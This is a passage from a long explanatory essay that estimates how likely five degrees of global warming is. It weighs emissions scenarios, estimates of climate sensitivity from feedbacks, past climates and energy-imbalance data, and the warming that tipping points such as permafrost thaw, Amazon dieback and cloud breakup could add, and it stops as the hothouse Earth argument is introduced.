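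Schmidt in turn concedes that others misused the projections. Banks and consultants treated them as predictions, and adaptation planners often assumed that one particular pathway was the most likely outcome. The IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions similarly said that such scenarios help explore high-end risks but do not represent typical business as usual.

### How much of the drop is progress

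Projected warming has fallen partly because of real progress and partly because the earlier high scenario was never likely. SSP5-8.5 leads to 4.6 degrees in 2100 and Medium to 2.9, a gap of 1.7 degrees. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, estimate that progress accounts for about 0.7 degrees of it. Their best guess at where the world had been heading was about 3.5 degrees, the average of the no-policy scenarios in the IPCC's 2022 database, and they then estimated 2.8 degrees for Medium. The remaining gap of about one degree is the difference between the average no-policy scenario and the extreme one.

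The estimate depends on the starting point, which nobody can observe. Some of the scenarios in that database already included cheaper clean energy, which makes progress look smaller. Hausfather's *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century* puts the typical no-policy scenario at the time of RCP8.5 at around four degrees, which would raise the estimate of progress to about 1.1 degrees. Climate Action Tracker, a group that monitors government policies, lowered its projection by one degree, from 3.6 in 2015 to 2.6 in 2026. A range of 0.7 to 1.1 degrees seems fair.

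Both simple explanations of the drop are therefore inadequate. The European Commission's *5 things you should know about climate scenarios* (2026) attributes the removal of the worst case to successful climate action, which greatly overstates the effect of policy. Pielke's explanation leaves out the years in which subsidies in Germany and Japan, and later Chinese investment, made solar panels cheap.

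On 16 May 2026, President Donald Trump posted that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its RCP8.5 projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) explain in their factcheck, *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario*, that the IPCC did not create RCP8.5, does not own it and has published nothing calling it wrong. Independent modelling teams write the scenarios, and CMIP, part of the World Climate Research Programme, coordinates them. RCP8.5 was also never a forecast, so lower emissions do not show that it was wrong.

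Trump's administration had made a better argument in an executive order of May 2025, which stated that RCP8.5 rested on highly unlikely assumptions about coal and that presenting it as likely was misleading. Hausfather and Peters had made the same point in 2020. The error in 2026 was to treat a criticism of how some people used the scenario as an admission by the IPCC. Even with the scenario retired, current policies still lead to nearly three degrees of warming.

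### Where current policies lead

In the Medium scenario, people emit about 2,814 billion tonnes between 2024 and 2100, roughly a third of the amount needed for five degrees of warming if the climate responds typically. Emissions are still 34 billion tonnes a year in 2100. Hausfather's review of studies published up to 2024 found a median projection of 2.7 degrees under current policies, with most central estimates between 2.3 and 3.0. Warming in Medium is near the top of that range, so a forecaster who uses it as the central case is assuming slightly more warming than the median projection.

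Today's policies are unlikely to stay the same for 75 years, because governments keep changing them. Hausfather thinks emissions are considerably more likely to fall below the current-policy path than to follow it, since over two decades policies have tightened and technology has improved faster than expected. Many IPCC authors are more pessimistic. In a 2024 survey by Wynes and colleagues, which Hausfather cites, 58% of the IPCC authors surveyed saw at least a 50% chance of three degrees or more of warming by 2100.

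### Forecasts that attach probabilities

Peiran Liu and Adrian Raftery (2021) used a statistical model to estimate the odds of different emissions paths. They modelled each country's population, income per person and carbon emitted per dollar of output, fitted the model to past decades and simulated the future many times. Their median forecast was about 2.8 degrees of warming in 2100, with a 90% range of roughly 2.1 to 3.9 and a 5% chance of staying below two degrees. Such a model assumes that the future will change about as fast as the past did, so it does not account for a sudden break in policy or technology.

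Kevin Rennert and colleagues (2022) asked ten specialists for ranges of future emissions as far ahead as 2300, allowing for changes in policy. They combined the answers with probabilistic projections of population and economic growth to make thousands of possible emissions paths. In *Certainties and Uncertainties* (2026), Sarofim ran 398 of those paths through 841 versions of a climate emulator, and warming passed 4.4 degrees by 2150 in about 15% of the runs. He cautioned that details could change as he corrected the code. He also considers the expert survey outdated because renewables and energy storage have improved faster than the experts expected.

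Frances Moore and colleagues (2022) built a model in which public opinion, climate policy, the cost of clean technology and the changing weather affect one another. They ran it 100,000 times and sorted the results into five groups, with warming in 2100 ranging from 1.8 degrees in the coolest group to 3.6 degrees in the warmest. The results depend on guesses about things that are hard to measure, such as how quickly governments respond to voters.

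Van Vuuren and colleagues call all three efforts valuable but adopted none, because of the judgments each requires. Older estimates show why they were wary. Hausfather's 2019 history reports that energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among possible no-policy futures, while a study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus gave a 35% chance of exceeding it by 2100. The 35% figure came largely from uncertainty about long-run economic growth.

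Estimating the chance of five degrees requires probabilities for emissions scenarios, which teams designing inputs for climate models can leave out. On this evidence, a reasonable estimate is about a 5% chance that emissions from 2024 to 2100 will reach High's total, though anything from 2% to 15% is defensible. Reaching that total would require governments to abandon existing policies and clean energy to stall, with both lasting for decades. The probability of reaching SSP5-8.5's total should be well below 1%, since annual emissions have nearly stopped rising and would have to triple.

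### What could still raise emissions

The most visible risk is that governments reverse their climate policies. Hausfather, Peters and Forster note that the Trump administration is rolling back climate policy, restricting new clean energy and ordering coal plants to stay open. The United States emits about five billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide a year. If it kept doing so until 2100 instead of cutting emissions steadily to zero by then, it would emit about 190 billion tonnes more, which would add less than a tenth of a degree of warming. Reaching the High scenario would take a similar reversal in most large economies, above all in China and India.

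Energy demand could also grow faster than modellers expect. If it grew by an extra half a percentage point a year, the world would be using about 45% more energy than expected after 75 years. Emissions would rise by as much only if the mix of fuels stayed the same, and cheap solar power makes that less likely than it was in 2011. The newest storylines have about a billion more people in 2100 in the middle case than the previous version, which would raise energy demand, but incomes per person are 10% to 25% lower in most cases, which would reduce it.

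The climate itself could add to the total, because thawing ground and dying forests release carbon that no energy model counts as emissions.

Warming is most likely to reach five degrees after 2100. At 55 billion tonnes a year, carbon dioxide alone adds about 0.25 degrees per decade, so a world that followed High to 3.3 degrees in 2100 and kept emitting at that rate would pass five degrees around 2170. In Van Vuuren and colleagues' similar extension of High, emissions stay slightly above their 2100 level until 2180 and then decline to net zero before 2300, by which time warming has settled at around six degrees. In their extension of Medium, emissions start to fall after 2100 and warming settles at about four degrees.

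These extensions were checked only against physical limits, such as the amount of fossil fuel in the ground, and High's total to 2300 may exceed even proven plus probable reserves. To put odds on five degrees by 2200, a forecaster would have to guess whether people will still burn fossil fuels at more than today's rate 150 years from now. Rennert's experts made guesses that far ahead, but they had no track record at that range.

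## How strongly the climate responds to a given rise in carbon dioxide

The High scenario leads to about 3.3 degrees of warming in 2100 if the climate responds as scientists expect, but the same emissions would cause more than four degrees if the climate is more sensitive. In 1979, a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013. In 2021 it narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4 degrees, which raised the lower end by a full degree but lowered the upper end by only half a degree.

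### Why the upper side is longer

If nothing else changed, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2 degrees. Feedbacks multiply that figure. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, use a short formula for the result:

ECS = 1.2 ÷ (1 − f)

Here f is the feedback factor, the extra warming that each degree of warming causes.

| Feedback factor | Multiplier | ECS (degrees) |
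|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Raising the feedback factor from 0.5 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1 adds 0.6 degrees of warming, then 1.0, then 2.0. A factor of 0.9 would give 12 degrees. At a factor of 1, each degree of warming would cause another full degree, and the temperature would never stop rising.

Raising the feedback factor therefore changes ECS more than lowering it by the same amount. Roe and Baker illustrate this with an average factor of 0.65 and a standard deviation (a measure of typical error) of 0.13, which were common values for climate models at the time. ECS is 3.4 degrees at the average factor, 2.5 degrees one standard deviation below it, and 5.5 degrees one standard deviation above it.

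More recent estimates of the feedbacks also give a lopsided range for ECS. In the IPCC's 2021 report, *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021) estimates from physical processes alone that each degree of warming makes the planet shed an extra 1.16 watts per square metre, with a 90% range of 0.51 to 1.81. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.93 watts per square metre. Dividing 3.93 by 1.16 gives an ECS of 3.4 degrees, and dividing it by the ends of the range gives 2.2 and 7.7. Water vapour amplifies warming the most, but clouds contribute the most uncertainty, because low clouds reflect sunlight and how many of them a warmer world will lose is uncertain.

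An equilibrium climate sensitivity of five degrees requires a feedback factor of 0.76, compared with 0.6 for the best estimate of three degrees. The difference of 0.16 would be a modest error for a quantity that scientists add up from several uncertain parts.

### Whether the error is really symmetric

The long upper side depends on both the formula and Roe and Baker's assumption that errors in the feedback factor follow a bell curve, with equal chances of being too high and too low. If scientists had stronger grounds for excluding a feedback factor of 0.8 than one of 0.4, high sensitivities would be less likely than the bell curve implies. The curve also gives some probability to factors of 1 or more, which would mean a runaway climate. Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, point out that Roe and Baker had to cut the curve off at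 1, so their distribution was not quite symmetric.

A separate criticism concerns the assumption that feedbacks stay equally strong as the planet warms. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another look at climate sensitivity*, argue that the extreme skew appears only in systems that are essentially linear in this way. Roe and Baker (2011), in *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity" by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, replied that the simplification is justified and that departures from it matter only for exotic and improbable events. Forecasts of climate catastrophe are concerned with improbable events, so these departures may still matter for them.

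Roe and Armour (2011), in *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, tested how far the assumptions would have to change to make the distribution of climate sensitivity less skewed. In the original model, the distance from the median up to the 95th percentile was four times the distance down to the 5th. The uncertainty in the feedback factor would have to be cut ten-thousandfold to make these distances equal, and halved even to bring the ratio down to two. Roe and Armour also expected errors in the feedback factor to be roughly symmetric, because estimates of feedbacks from the temperature record depend on how hard people have pushed the climate, and the uncertainty about that push is nearly the same in both directions.

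The objection therefore shortens the upper side but doesn't remove it. The IPCC's current range is two to five degrees, with a best estimate of three, so the top of the range is twice as far from the best estimate as the bottom.

Roe and Baker's more pessimistic conclusion, that better research would barely reduce the odds of high sensitivity, does not hold up as well. Hannart and colleagues confirmed that the chance of an ECS between 4.5 and 8 degrees stays at 18% to 20% while the standard deviation of the feedback factor varies between 0.10 and 0.20. But that interval is misleading, because a narrower distribution moves probability into it from higher values. With the same formula, cutting the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.10 lowers the chance of more than 8 degrees from about 12% to 2%. Cutting it to 0.05 also lowers the chance of 4.5 to 8 degrees to below 5%.

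### What the warming so far can show

The warming since the nineteenth century offers a way to estimate sensitivity without modelling each feedback. Some of the forcing has already produced warming, and the rest is still heating the ocean. Subtracting the second part gives

ECS = 3.93 × warming ÷ (forcing − energy imbalance)

The energy imbalance is the difference between the energy the planet absorbs and the energy it sends back to space. With 1.37 degrees of human-caused warming, a forcing of 3.10 watts per square metre and an imbalance of 1.12, the ECS comes to about 2.7 degrees.

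The weak point is the forcing, because nobody knows precisely how much aerosols cool the planet. Most of their effect comes from making clouds brighter, which is hard to measure. The IPCC's 90% range for aerosol forcing in 2019 was −1.7 to −0.4 watts per square metre. If aerosols cool the planet more, then a smaller net forcing caused the 1.37 degrees of warming, so the climate must be more sensitive. The same warming implies an ECS of about 4.0 degrees if aerosol cooling is at the strong end of the range, and about 2.0 degrees if it is at the weak end.

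*Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) explains that a sensitive climate model with strong aerosol cooling and an insensitive one with weak cooling can produce almost the same record of past temperatures. The two models' temperatures would diverge as the air gets cleaner. The air has been getting cleaner since about 1980, when global emissions of sulphur dioxide, the source of much of the aerosol, began to fall.

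The calculation also assumes that feedbacks will be as strong in the future as they have been so far. Changes in the Pacific suggest this may be wrong. Over recent decades the eastern tropical Pacific has cooled, although most models simulated warming. Cool water there helps to maintain low, bright clouds that reflect sunlight. If the region eventually warms, some of those clouds will disappear and the planet will absorb more sunlight. Scientists call this dependence of feedbacks on where warming happens the pattern effect.

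The IPCC expects the pattern of warming to change over several decades in a way that strengthens feedbacks, but it found too little evidence to estimate a likely range for the change. It concluded that the temperature record gives a firm lower limit on ECS but cannot set an upper limit by itself.

### What past climates imply

The coldest part of the last ice age provides the best single piece of evidence against very high sensitivity. *Why low-end ‘climate sensitivity’ can now be ruled out* (Forster, Hausfather and colleagues, 2020) puts the cooling then at about three to seven degrees. Ice sheets reflected sunlight, the air was dusty and greenhouse gas levels were low. Suppose, in round numbers, that together these took away eight watts per square metre and the planet cooled by five degrees. A doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.93 watts, would then cause 5 ÷ 8 × 3.93, or about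 2.5 degrees, of warming. If the ECS were 4.5 degrees, the loss must have been only 4.4 watts, and scientists must have greatly overestimated the effect of the ice and dust.

Estimates from an ice age may not apply well to a much warmer world, though. The IPCC concluded from models and past climates that feedbacks amplify warming more as the planet gets hotter. An estimate from a cold period could therefore be too low for a world four or five degrees warmer, even if every measurement is right.

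Past warm periods give higher estimates of ECS. Boardman and colleagues cite research on the late Miocene, several million years ago, that fits an ECS of around four degrees. In the middle of the Pliocene, about three million years ago, carbon dioxide was at roughly 400 parts per million, slightly below today's level. The world was one to three degrees warmer than in pre-industrial times according to the 2020 estimate, and the IPCC's later figure is near or above the top of that range. A rise from 278 to 400 parts per million is only about half a doubling, so three degrees of warming would mean nearly six degrees for a full doubling.

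That figure is an Earth system sensitivity, which, unlike ECS, includes the slow growth and retreat of ice sheets. It takes in the extra sunlight that the planet absorbs after ice sheets have shrunk and forests have spread towards the poles, and it can be much larger than ECS.

The last time carbon dioxide was this high, in the Pliocene, the world was about three degrees warmer and the seas were many metres higher, but the planet had had thousands of years to adjust. The ice sheets on Greenland and Antarctica will not shrink to their Pliocene size by 2100, so the extra warming from their loss will not arrive by then either. Like ECS, a comparison with the Pliocene also assumes that the concentration stays fixed.

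Even differences in ECS overstate differences in warming this century, because a more sensitive planet takes longer to reach its final temperature. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), give a 66% range for ECS of 2.6 to 4.1 degrees, so the top is 58% above the bottom. Their range for warming late this century under RCP8.5 is 3.0 to 4.2 degrees above the 1985–2005 average, so the top is 40% above the bottom.

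### Combining the evidence

Sherwood and colleagues wanted a range that used all of this evidence at once. They worked with "effective" sensitivity, which they estimated from how a model climate behaves in the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. It leaves out most of the slow changes in ice sheets, and it tracks the warming that models simulate for this century under high emissions more closely than TCR does. (TCR remains the more natural measure for a moderate, steady rise.)

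Sherwood and colleagues used a Bayesian method, which starts with a spread of probabilities over possible sensitivities, called the prior, and adjusts them according to how well each value explains the evidence. In an invented example, the process evidence is twice as likely if the sensitivity is three degrees as if it is five, the historical record is equally likely under both, and the ice age evidence is four times as likely under three. Multiplying these ratios gives combined evidence that favours three degrees over five by eight to one. This multiplication is valid only if the lines of evidence are independent. If the same faulty model had shaped two of them, the true odds would be less lopsided, and Sherwood and colleagues did use climate models to help interpret all three.

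Their main calculation gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 degrees for effective sensitivity and a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7. They then tried to break it:

- Replacing many of the bell curves with distributions that allow more surprises widened the 90% range to 2.2 to 4.9.
- Leaving out the process evidence widened it to 2.0 to 5.2.
- Starting from a prior in which every sensitivity was equally likely, instead of every total strength of the feedbacks, moved it to 2.4 to 5.7.
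- Using that second prior and also leaving out the process evidence gave 2.3 to 6.9.

The lower end of the range hardly moved in any of these tests, but the upper end moved by more than two degrees. As with the bell curve, choosing a prior means deciding how to represent ignorance before looking at the evidence. Sherwood and colleagues preferred their main version because the alternative assumes that strong feedbacks of one kind tend to come with weak ones of another, and they knew of no general reason for that. Across the tests they thought reasonable, the chance of an ECS above 4.5 degrees was 6% to 18%.

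The IPCC drew on this work a year later. Its best estimate of ECS was 3 degrees, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 and a very likely range of 2 to 5. Its best estimate of TCR was 1.8 degrees, with a likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 and a very likely range of 1.2 to 2.4. It had only medium confidence in the five-degree upper limit for ECS because it could not rule out higher values.

### The energy imbalance and the case for a higher estimate

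Since 2021 the planet has been gaining heat faster than models projected. *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming* (Forster, Rosen and colleagues, 2026) puts the average rate of heat gain at 1.12 watts per square metre for 2013 to 2025, up from 0.79 for 2006 to 2018.

James Hansen, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies for three decades, is the best-known advocate of a higher sensitivity. In 2025 he and his colleagues argued for an ECS of about 4.5 degrees. As Boardman and colleagues summarise the argument, the Earth now reflects less sunlight than it used to, which implies a feedback strong enough to give 4.5 degrees. In the formula, an ECS of 4.5 degrees requires a feedback factor of 0.73 instead of 0.6.

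The estimate from Hansen's group lies within the IPCC's very likely range. The group differs from the IPCC mainly in treating that value as the central estimate, while the IPCC places it in the upper part of the range. Hansen's group cites the darkening of the planet as evidence of strong feedbacks, but cleaner air also darkens the planet, because clouds with fewer particles in them reflect less light. The more of the darkening that cleaner air caused, the less feedbacks can account for. The group also finds support in past climates, but Sherwood and colleagues found that the ice age evidence counts against values above 4.5°C.

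Gunnar Myhre and colleagues made a narrower argument in *Science* in 2025. They compared 37 climate models with satellite measurements since 2001, according to *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (2025), a summary from CICERO, the Norwegian institute that led the work. Models with high and low sensitivity produce similar total energy imbalances, so the total alone can't be used to determine sensitivity, but the changes in absorbed sunlight and emitted heat behind it differ. In a sensitive model, clouds and ice retreat quickly, so the planet absorbs much more sunlight, and its warmer surface sends much more heat to space. Both changes are small in a model with low sensitivity.

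The satellites recorded large changes in both. Models with an ECS below 2.9 degrees showed much smaller increases in absorbed sunlight than the satellites measured. Those below 2.5 degrees could not match the measurements even after the researchers allowed for models possibly underestimating the effect of cleaner air.

Measurements of Earth's energy imbalance are mainly evidence against low sensitivity, and they affect the upper end indirectly. Suppose the IPCC's ranges put 17% of the probability below 2.5 degrees and 5% above five. Ruling out everything below 2.5 degrees and spreading that 17% proportionally over the rest would raise the chance of more than five degrees from 5% to about 6%. The middle of the range would move up more noticeably. Researchers still disagree about why the imbalance has grown so fast. In *Constraints on climate change stabilization based on observations of Earth's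 energy imbalance*, Douville and Allan (2026) use the measurements to project how long the planet will keep gaining heat, and call for better research into the causes of the rise.

### How an emergent constraint works

Two 2026 studies used the same basic method, an emergent constraint, to estimate TCR from recent observations, but reached different answers.

1. Choose something measurable that should be related to future warming for a physical reason. A model with strong feedbacks, for example, should have warmed quickly since the 1970s and should also have a high TCR.
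2. Work out both numbers for every available climate model.
3. Plot the models and draw the line that fits them best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models which warmed by 0.2 degrees per decade have a TCR of 1.7 on average, and models which warmed by 0.3 have a TCR of 2.5.
4. Measure the real warming. If it was 0.22 degrees per decade, the line gives a TCR of 1.86.
5. Add the uncertainty. The models do not lie exactly on the line, and natural swings may have made the measured warming faster or slower than it would otherwise have been.

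A small error in the fourth step matters. If a natural cool spell had hidden 0.026 degrees of warming per decade, the TCR in this example would be 0.2 degrees too low.

The method cannot detect a mistake that all the models share. If every model gets the eastern Pacific wrong in the same way, the line may fit the models well and the real planet badly. Modellers also adjust many models to match the observed temperature record, which makes that record less useful for separating good models from bad ones.

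### Why the two studies disagree

Boardman and colleagues used 31 models and the warming between 1975–1985 and 2014–2024 to estimate a transient climate response (TCR) of 1.81 degrees, with a very likely range of 1.28 to 2.33, almost the same as the IPCC's. Adding the years from 2020 to 2024 raised the central estimate by less than 0.05 degrees. They concluded that the record heat of 2023 and 2024 does not justify higher estimates of future warming.

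*Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) proposes 1.9 to 2.6 degrees. It uses temperature too, along with satellite measurements of absorbed sunlight and outgoing heat. Its separate estimates show where the difference comes from.

| Study and evidence | Period | Best estimate of TCR | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boardman and colleagues, temperature | 1975–2024 | 1.81 | 1.28–2.33 |
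| Gyuleva and colleagues, temperature | 1981–2024 | 1.7 | 1.2–2.2 |
| The same, with natural swings removed | 1981–2024 | 1.8 | up to 2.3 |
| The same, recent years only | 2001–2024 | 2.0 | up to 2.6 |
| Gyuleva and colleagues, sunlight and heat | 2001–2024 | 2.4 | 1.8–3.0 |

The two studies nearly agree on temperature since about 1980. They differ when Gyuleva and colleagues include the energy measurements and give weight to the period since 2001.

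Natural variability explains some of the difference from older estimates. Gyuleva and colleagues trained a statistical model to recognise natural swings from maps of surface temperature, then subtracted them from the observed trend. For 1981 to 2014, which included a slowdown in surface warming, the correction raised the estimated TCR by 0.21 degrees. For 1981 to 2024 it added only 0.1, because later warming had already offset much of the slowdown. They estimate that earlier studies ending in 2014 put TCR about 0.3 degrees too low.

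The sea-surface pattern is harder to handle. Boardman and colleagues mention that it may weaken the link between past and future warming, but they do not correct for it. When they tested natural variability 2.7 times as large as they had assumed, their range widened to 1.18 to 2.42 and its centre did not change. A cool eastern Pacific, however, would bias the estimate in one direction. The statistical filter that Gyuleva and colleagues use removes part of this effect if the pattern is partly natural variability. If the pattern is a lasting response to greenhouse gases and the models miss it, the filter cannot fully correct for it.

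A trend from 2001 to 2024 covers only 24 years, and the last two were exceptionally hot and coincided with an El Niño. In a conference summary of the same work, Gyuleva and colleagues say that estimates from shorter and more recent trends are much more uncertain. They cannot rule out natural variability as the reason the estimate from the recent temperature trend is higher than the one from the longer trend.

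Gyuleva and colleagues' final range is also narrower than the evidence warrants. They took the overlap between the temperature estimates and the energy estimate, reasoning that the best models should match both. The overlap spans only 0.7 degrees, while the energy estimate alone spans 1.2. When two measurements disagree, researchers usually widen the range, since one of them may be wrong. No model matched both the temperature trend since 1981 and the energy trend since 2001, and only one family of models matched both when the two trends started in 2001. The models may therefore share a fault in how they link temperature to energy, a possibility that Gyuleva and colleagues accept. Differences between the real and modelled distributions of aerosols could also have affected the comparison.

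Longer temperature records should help. If the faster warming of recent years continues after the current El Niño fades, estimates from the full period since 1975 will rise towards the higher range. If it does not, the estimate from the period since 2001 will fall. More years of satellite data would help less, because the main uncertainty in the energy estimate is the spread among the models.

For now, a reasonable estimate of TCR for forecasting is about 1.9 degrees, with a 90% range of roughly 1.4 to 2.5. This gives some weight to the energy measurements without treating the long temperature record as mistaken. The same evidence supports a central estimate of ECS slightly above three degrees, with a 90% range of about 2.3 to 5.2. That makes five degrees of warming somewhat more likely than the IPCC's 2021 ranges imply.

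## Whether tipping points could carry warming to five degrees

Climate sensitivity leaves out the extra carbon that warming releases from soils and forests, as well as slow changes such as the loss of ice sheets. Some of these changes may have tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the Earth system keeps changing by itself. For example, as the Greenland ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster, so past some temperature the loss would continue even if global warming stopped.

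Arguments about tipping points often fail to separate three claims: that the world will probably cross some of them, that crossing them would add to global warming, and that the added warming would cause further warming until the Earth reached a much hotter state. Each claim needs its own evidence, since an ice sheet, for example, can collapse without warming the planet much.

### Which tipping points the world is likely to cross

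*Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) is the usual starting point. It reviews more than 300 studies and lists 16 parts of the Earth system that probably have a tipping point, with a lowest, best and highest estimate of the temperature at which each would tip. Today's warming of 1.4 degrees has reached the lowest estimate for seven of them. The paper calls crossing a tipping point "likely" once warming passes the best estimate, which is a looser standard than the IPCC's probability of at least 66%.

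Deutloff, Held and Lenton (2025), in *High probability of triggering climate tipping points under current policies*, used the catalogue to estimate tipping probabilities. They treated the lowest and highest estimates of each threshold as the 5th and 95th percentiles, then ran a climate emulator 5,000 times with different thresholds and climate responses. Under SSP2-4.5, an older scenario close to current policies, nine of the 16 tipping points were more likely than not to be triggered by 2500. The probability was above 90% for coral reefs, Barents Sea ice, abrupt permafrost thaw and the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica, and 39% for the Atlantic overturning circulation.

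These percentages are less precise than they look, because the thresholds behind them are expert judgments. A 2009 expert survey implied a 34% chance that West Antarctica would tip by 2200 under similar warming, compared with 96% in the newer study. The estimates for the Amazon are closer, at 48% and 44%.

Later work has mostly made small changes to the catalogue. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* lowered the best estimate of the tipping point for coral reefs from 1.5 degrees to 1.2, which the world has already passed. Researchers have revised their views more on how tipping in one place affects another, which matters for the hothouse argument below.

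Continued warming will very likely cross some tipping points. Crossing one starts a change that may take a very long time, and most of these changes have little effect on global temperature.

### How much warming they would add

Armstrong McKay and colleagues also estimated how long each change would take and how much it would alter the global average temperature.

| Change | Threshold in degrees (range) | Time to unfold | Effect on global temperature |
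|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt permafrost thaw | 1.5 (1.0–2.3) | 200 years | +0.04 per degree of warming by 2100, +0.11 by 2300 |
| Permafrost collapse | 4.0 (3.0–6.0) | 50 years | +0.2 to +0.4 |
| Amazon dieback | 3.5 (2.0–6.0) | 100 years | +0.1 if partial, +0.2 if total |
| Loss of mountain glaciers | 2.0 (1.5–3.0) | 200 years | +0.08 |
| Loss of Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 years | +0.13 |
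| Loss of West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 (1.0–3.0) | 2,000 years | +0.05 |
| Loss of Arctic winter sea ice | 6.3 (4.5–8.7) | 20 years | +0.6 |
| Loss of main East Antarctic ice sheet | 7.5 (5.0–10.0) | over 10,000 years | +0.6 |
| Collapse of Atlantic overturning | 4.0 (1.4–8.0) | 50 years | −0.5 |

Permafrost, the frozen ground of the far north, worries people most because it holds about 1,035 billion tonnes of carbon. If all of that became carbon dioxide, it would roughly equal everything people emit from 2024 to 2100 in the High scenario. But only part of it can escape quickly. Most of the thaw is gradual and has no threshold. Abrupt thaw happens where slopes slump or the ground sinks and forms lakes, exposing deeper soil. In the collapse scenario, microbes digesting the thawed soil give off enough heat to thaw more of it, which some researchers call the "compost bomb".

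Permafrost collapse would release 125 to 250 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 460 to 920 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At 0.45 degrees per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, the straight-line rule gives 0.2 to 0.4 degrees of warming. The catalogue by Armstrong McKay and colleagues gives the same range, but with low confidence, and the estimate may be too high. Deutloff and colleagues cite a modelling study in which the most vulnerable region released only 23 billion tonnes of carbon by 2300 under the highest emissions, while the catalogue assumes at least 100 billion. They also note that most studies do not treat collapse as a separate process.

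The Amazon makes about a third of its own rain, because trees return water to the air. If enough of them die, the rest may dry out and turn into savanna. Deforestation probably lowers the threshold for this dieback. Most recent climate models do not produce a dieback, but they also underestimate how many trees are already dying, so they are weak evidence that the forest is stable. Even total dieback would have a limited effect on global temperature, because it would release about 75 billion tonnes of carbon, equal to six or seven years of current carbon dioxide emissions.

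Losing ice also adds warming. Arctic summer sea ice has no tipping point and shrinks in step with warming. Its complete loss would add about 0.25 degrees, which climate models already include. The two largest ice effects in the table have thresholds around or above five degrees, so they could add to warming that has already reached five degrees but are unlikely to raise it from three degrees to five.

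The evidence suggests that methane under the seabed is less dangerous than its reputation. It is held in hydrates, ice-like solids kept stable by cold and pressure. Deposits lie at different depths and temperatures and would destabilise at different times, so Armstrong McKay and colleagues class them as a gradual feedback without a shared threshold. Much of the methane also dissolves in seawater, where microbes consume it. The IPCC concluded in 2021 that hydrates were very unlikely to make a detectable difference to emissions this century.

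A collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation would cool the North Atlantic region by four to ten degrees and warm the Southern Hemisphere, lowering the global average temperature by about half a degree. Confidence in that estimate is also low. The regional cooling would still harm northern Europe, but not all tipping points can be counted as extra global warming.

At four degrees of warming, permafrost collapse, abrupt thaw and Amazon dieback would together add about 0.5 to 0.8 degrees in the first century or so. That could take warming past five degrees if the world were already heading for 4.4, but not if it were heading for three.

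Deutloff and colleagues got similar results by simulating the same three changes year by year. Under SSP2-4.5, the changes added a median of 0.13 degrees by 2100, with a 90% range of 0.01 to 0.59. Under SSP5-8.5, the median was 0.40 and the top of the range was 1.11. The top figures are probably too high, because they come mostly from runs with a very sensitive climate, and this version of the emulator included too many such runs. Its 95th percentile for ECS was 6.6 degrees, compared with the IPCC's five.

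### The clouds that could break up

The largest proposed tipping point by far is the breakup of stratocumulus, the low clouds that cover large areas of subtropical ocean and reflect a lot of sunlight. These clouds survive because their tops lose heat to space, and the cooled air sinks and stirs up moisture from the sea. More greenhouse gas above the clouds slows that heat loss. In 2019 Tapio Schneider and colleagues simulated a patch of this ocean in fine detail and found that the clouds broke up when carbon dioxide passed about 1,200 parts per million. In the simulation, the breakup warmed the planet by another eight degrees, and the clouds returned only after carbon dioxide had fallen well below 1,200.

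A jump of eight degrees would be a catastrophe by any definition, but it is not a route to five degrees, because with an ECS of three, 1,200 parts per million would eventually warm the planet by more than six degrees even if no clouds broke up. The concentration would also reach only about 915 parts per million in 2100, even if all the carbon dioxide emitted in the High scenario stayed in the air. Other greenhouse gases would bring the threshold somewhat closer, and another century of following High would bring it closer still.

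Armstrong McKay and colleagues list cloud breakup as uncertain because evidence is limited. To simulate one patch of cloud well, Schneider's group had to represent the rest of the world crudely, so their estimated threshold for breakup could be too high or too low. In a forecast, cloud breakup belongs in the tail beyond five degrees.

### The hothouse Earth argument

In a 2018 paper, Will Steffen and colleagues made the best-known version of the claim that warming could feed on itself. They suggested that past some threshold, perhaps as low as two degrees, feedbacks might push the planet towards a "Hothouse Earth" some four to five degrees warmer than pre-industrial levels, even if people cut their emissions. This would take centuries or millennia. They offered the two-degree figure as a precaution and had no model that produced it.

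"Trajectories of the Earth System in the Anthropocene" estimated that carbon feedbacks, including weaker absorption by land and sea, would add about 0.47 degrees by 2100 to a world at two degrees, leaving it well short of five. That is a little under a quarter of a degree for each degree of warming. If that extra warming caused further warming in the same proportion, the total would come to about 2.6 degrees. Getting from two to five would take 0.6 degrees of extra warming per degree. The argument for five degrees therefore depends on slower processes and on tipping points setting one another off.

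Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, in *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory* (2026), restate the case with newer evidence. They distinguish a hothouse state, the hot world of the far future, from a hothouse trajectory, the point at which the planet becomes committed to it. They have four main pieces of evidence:

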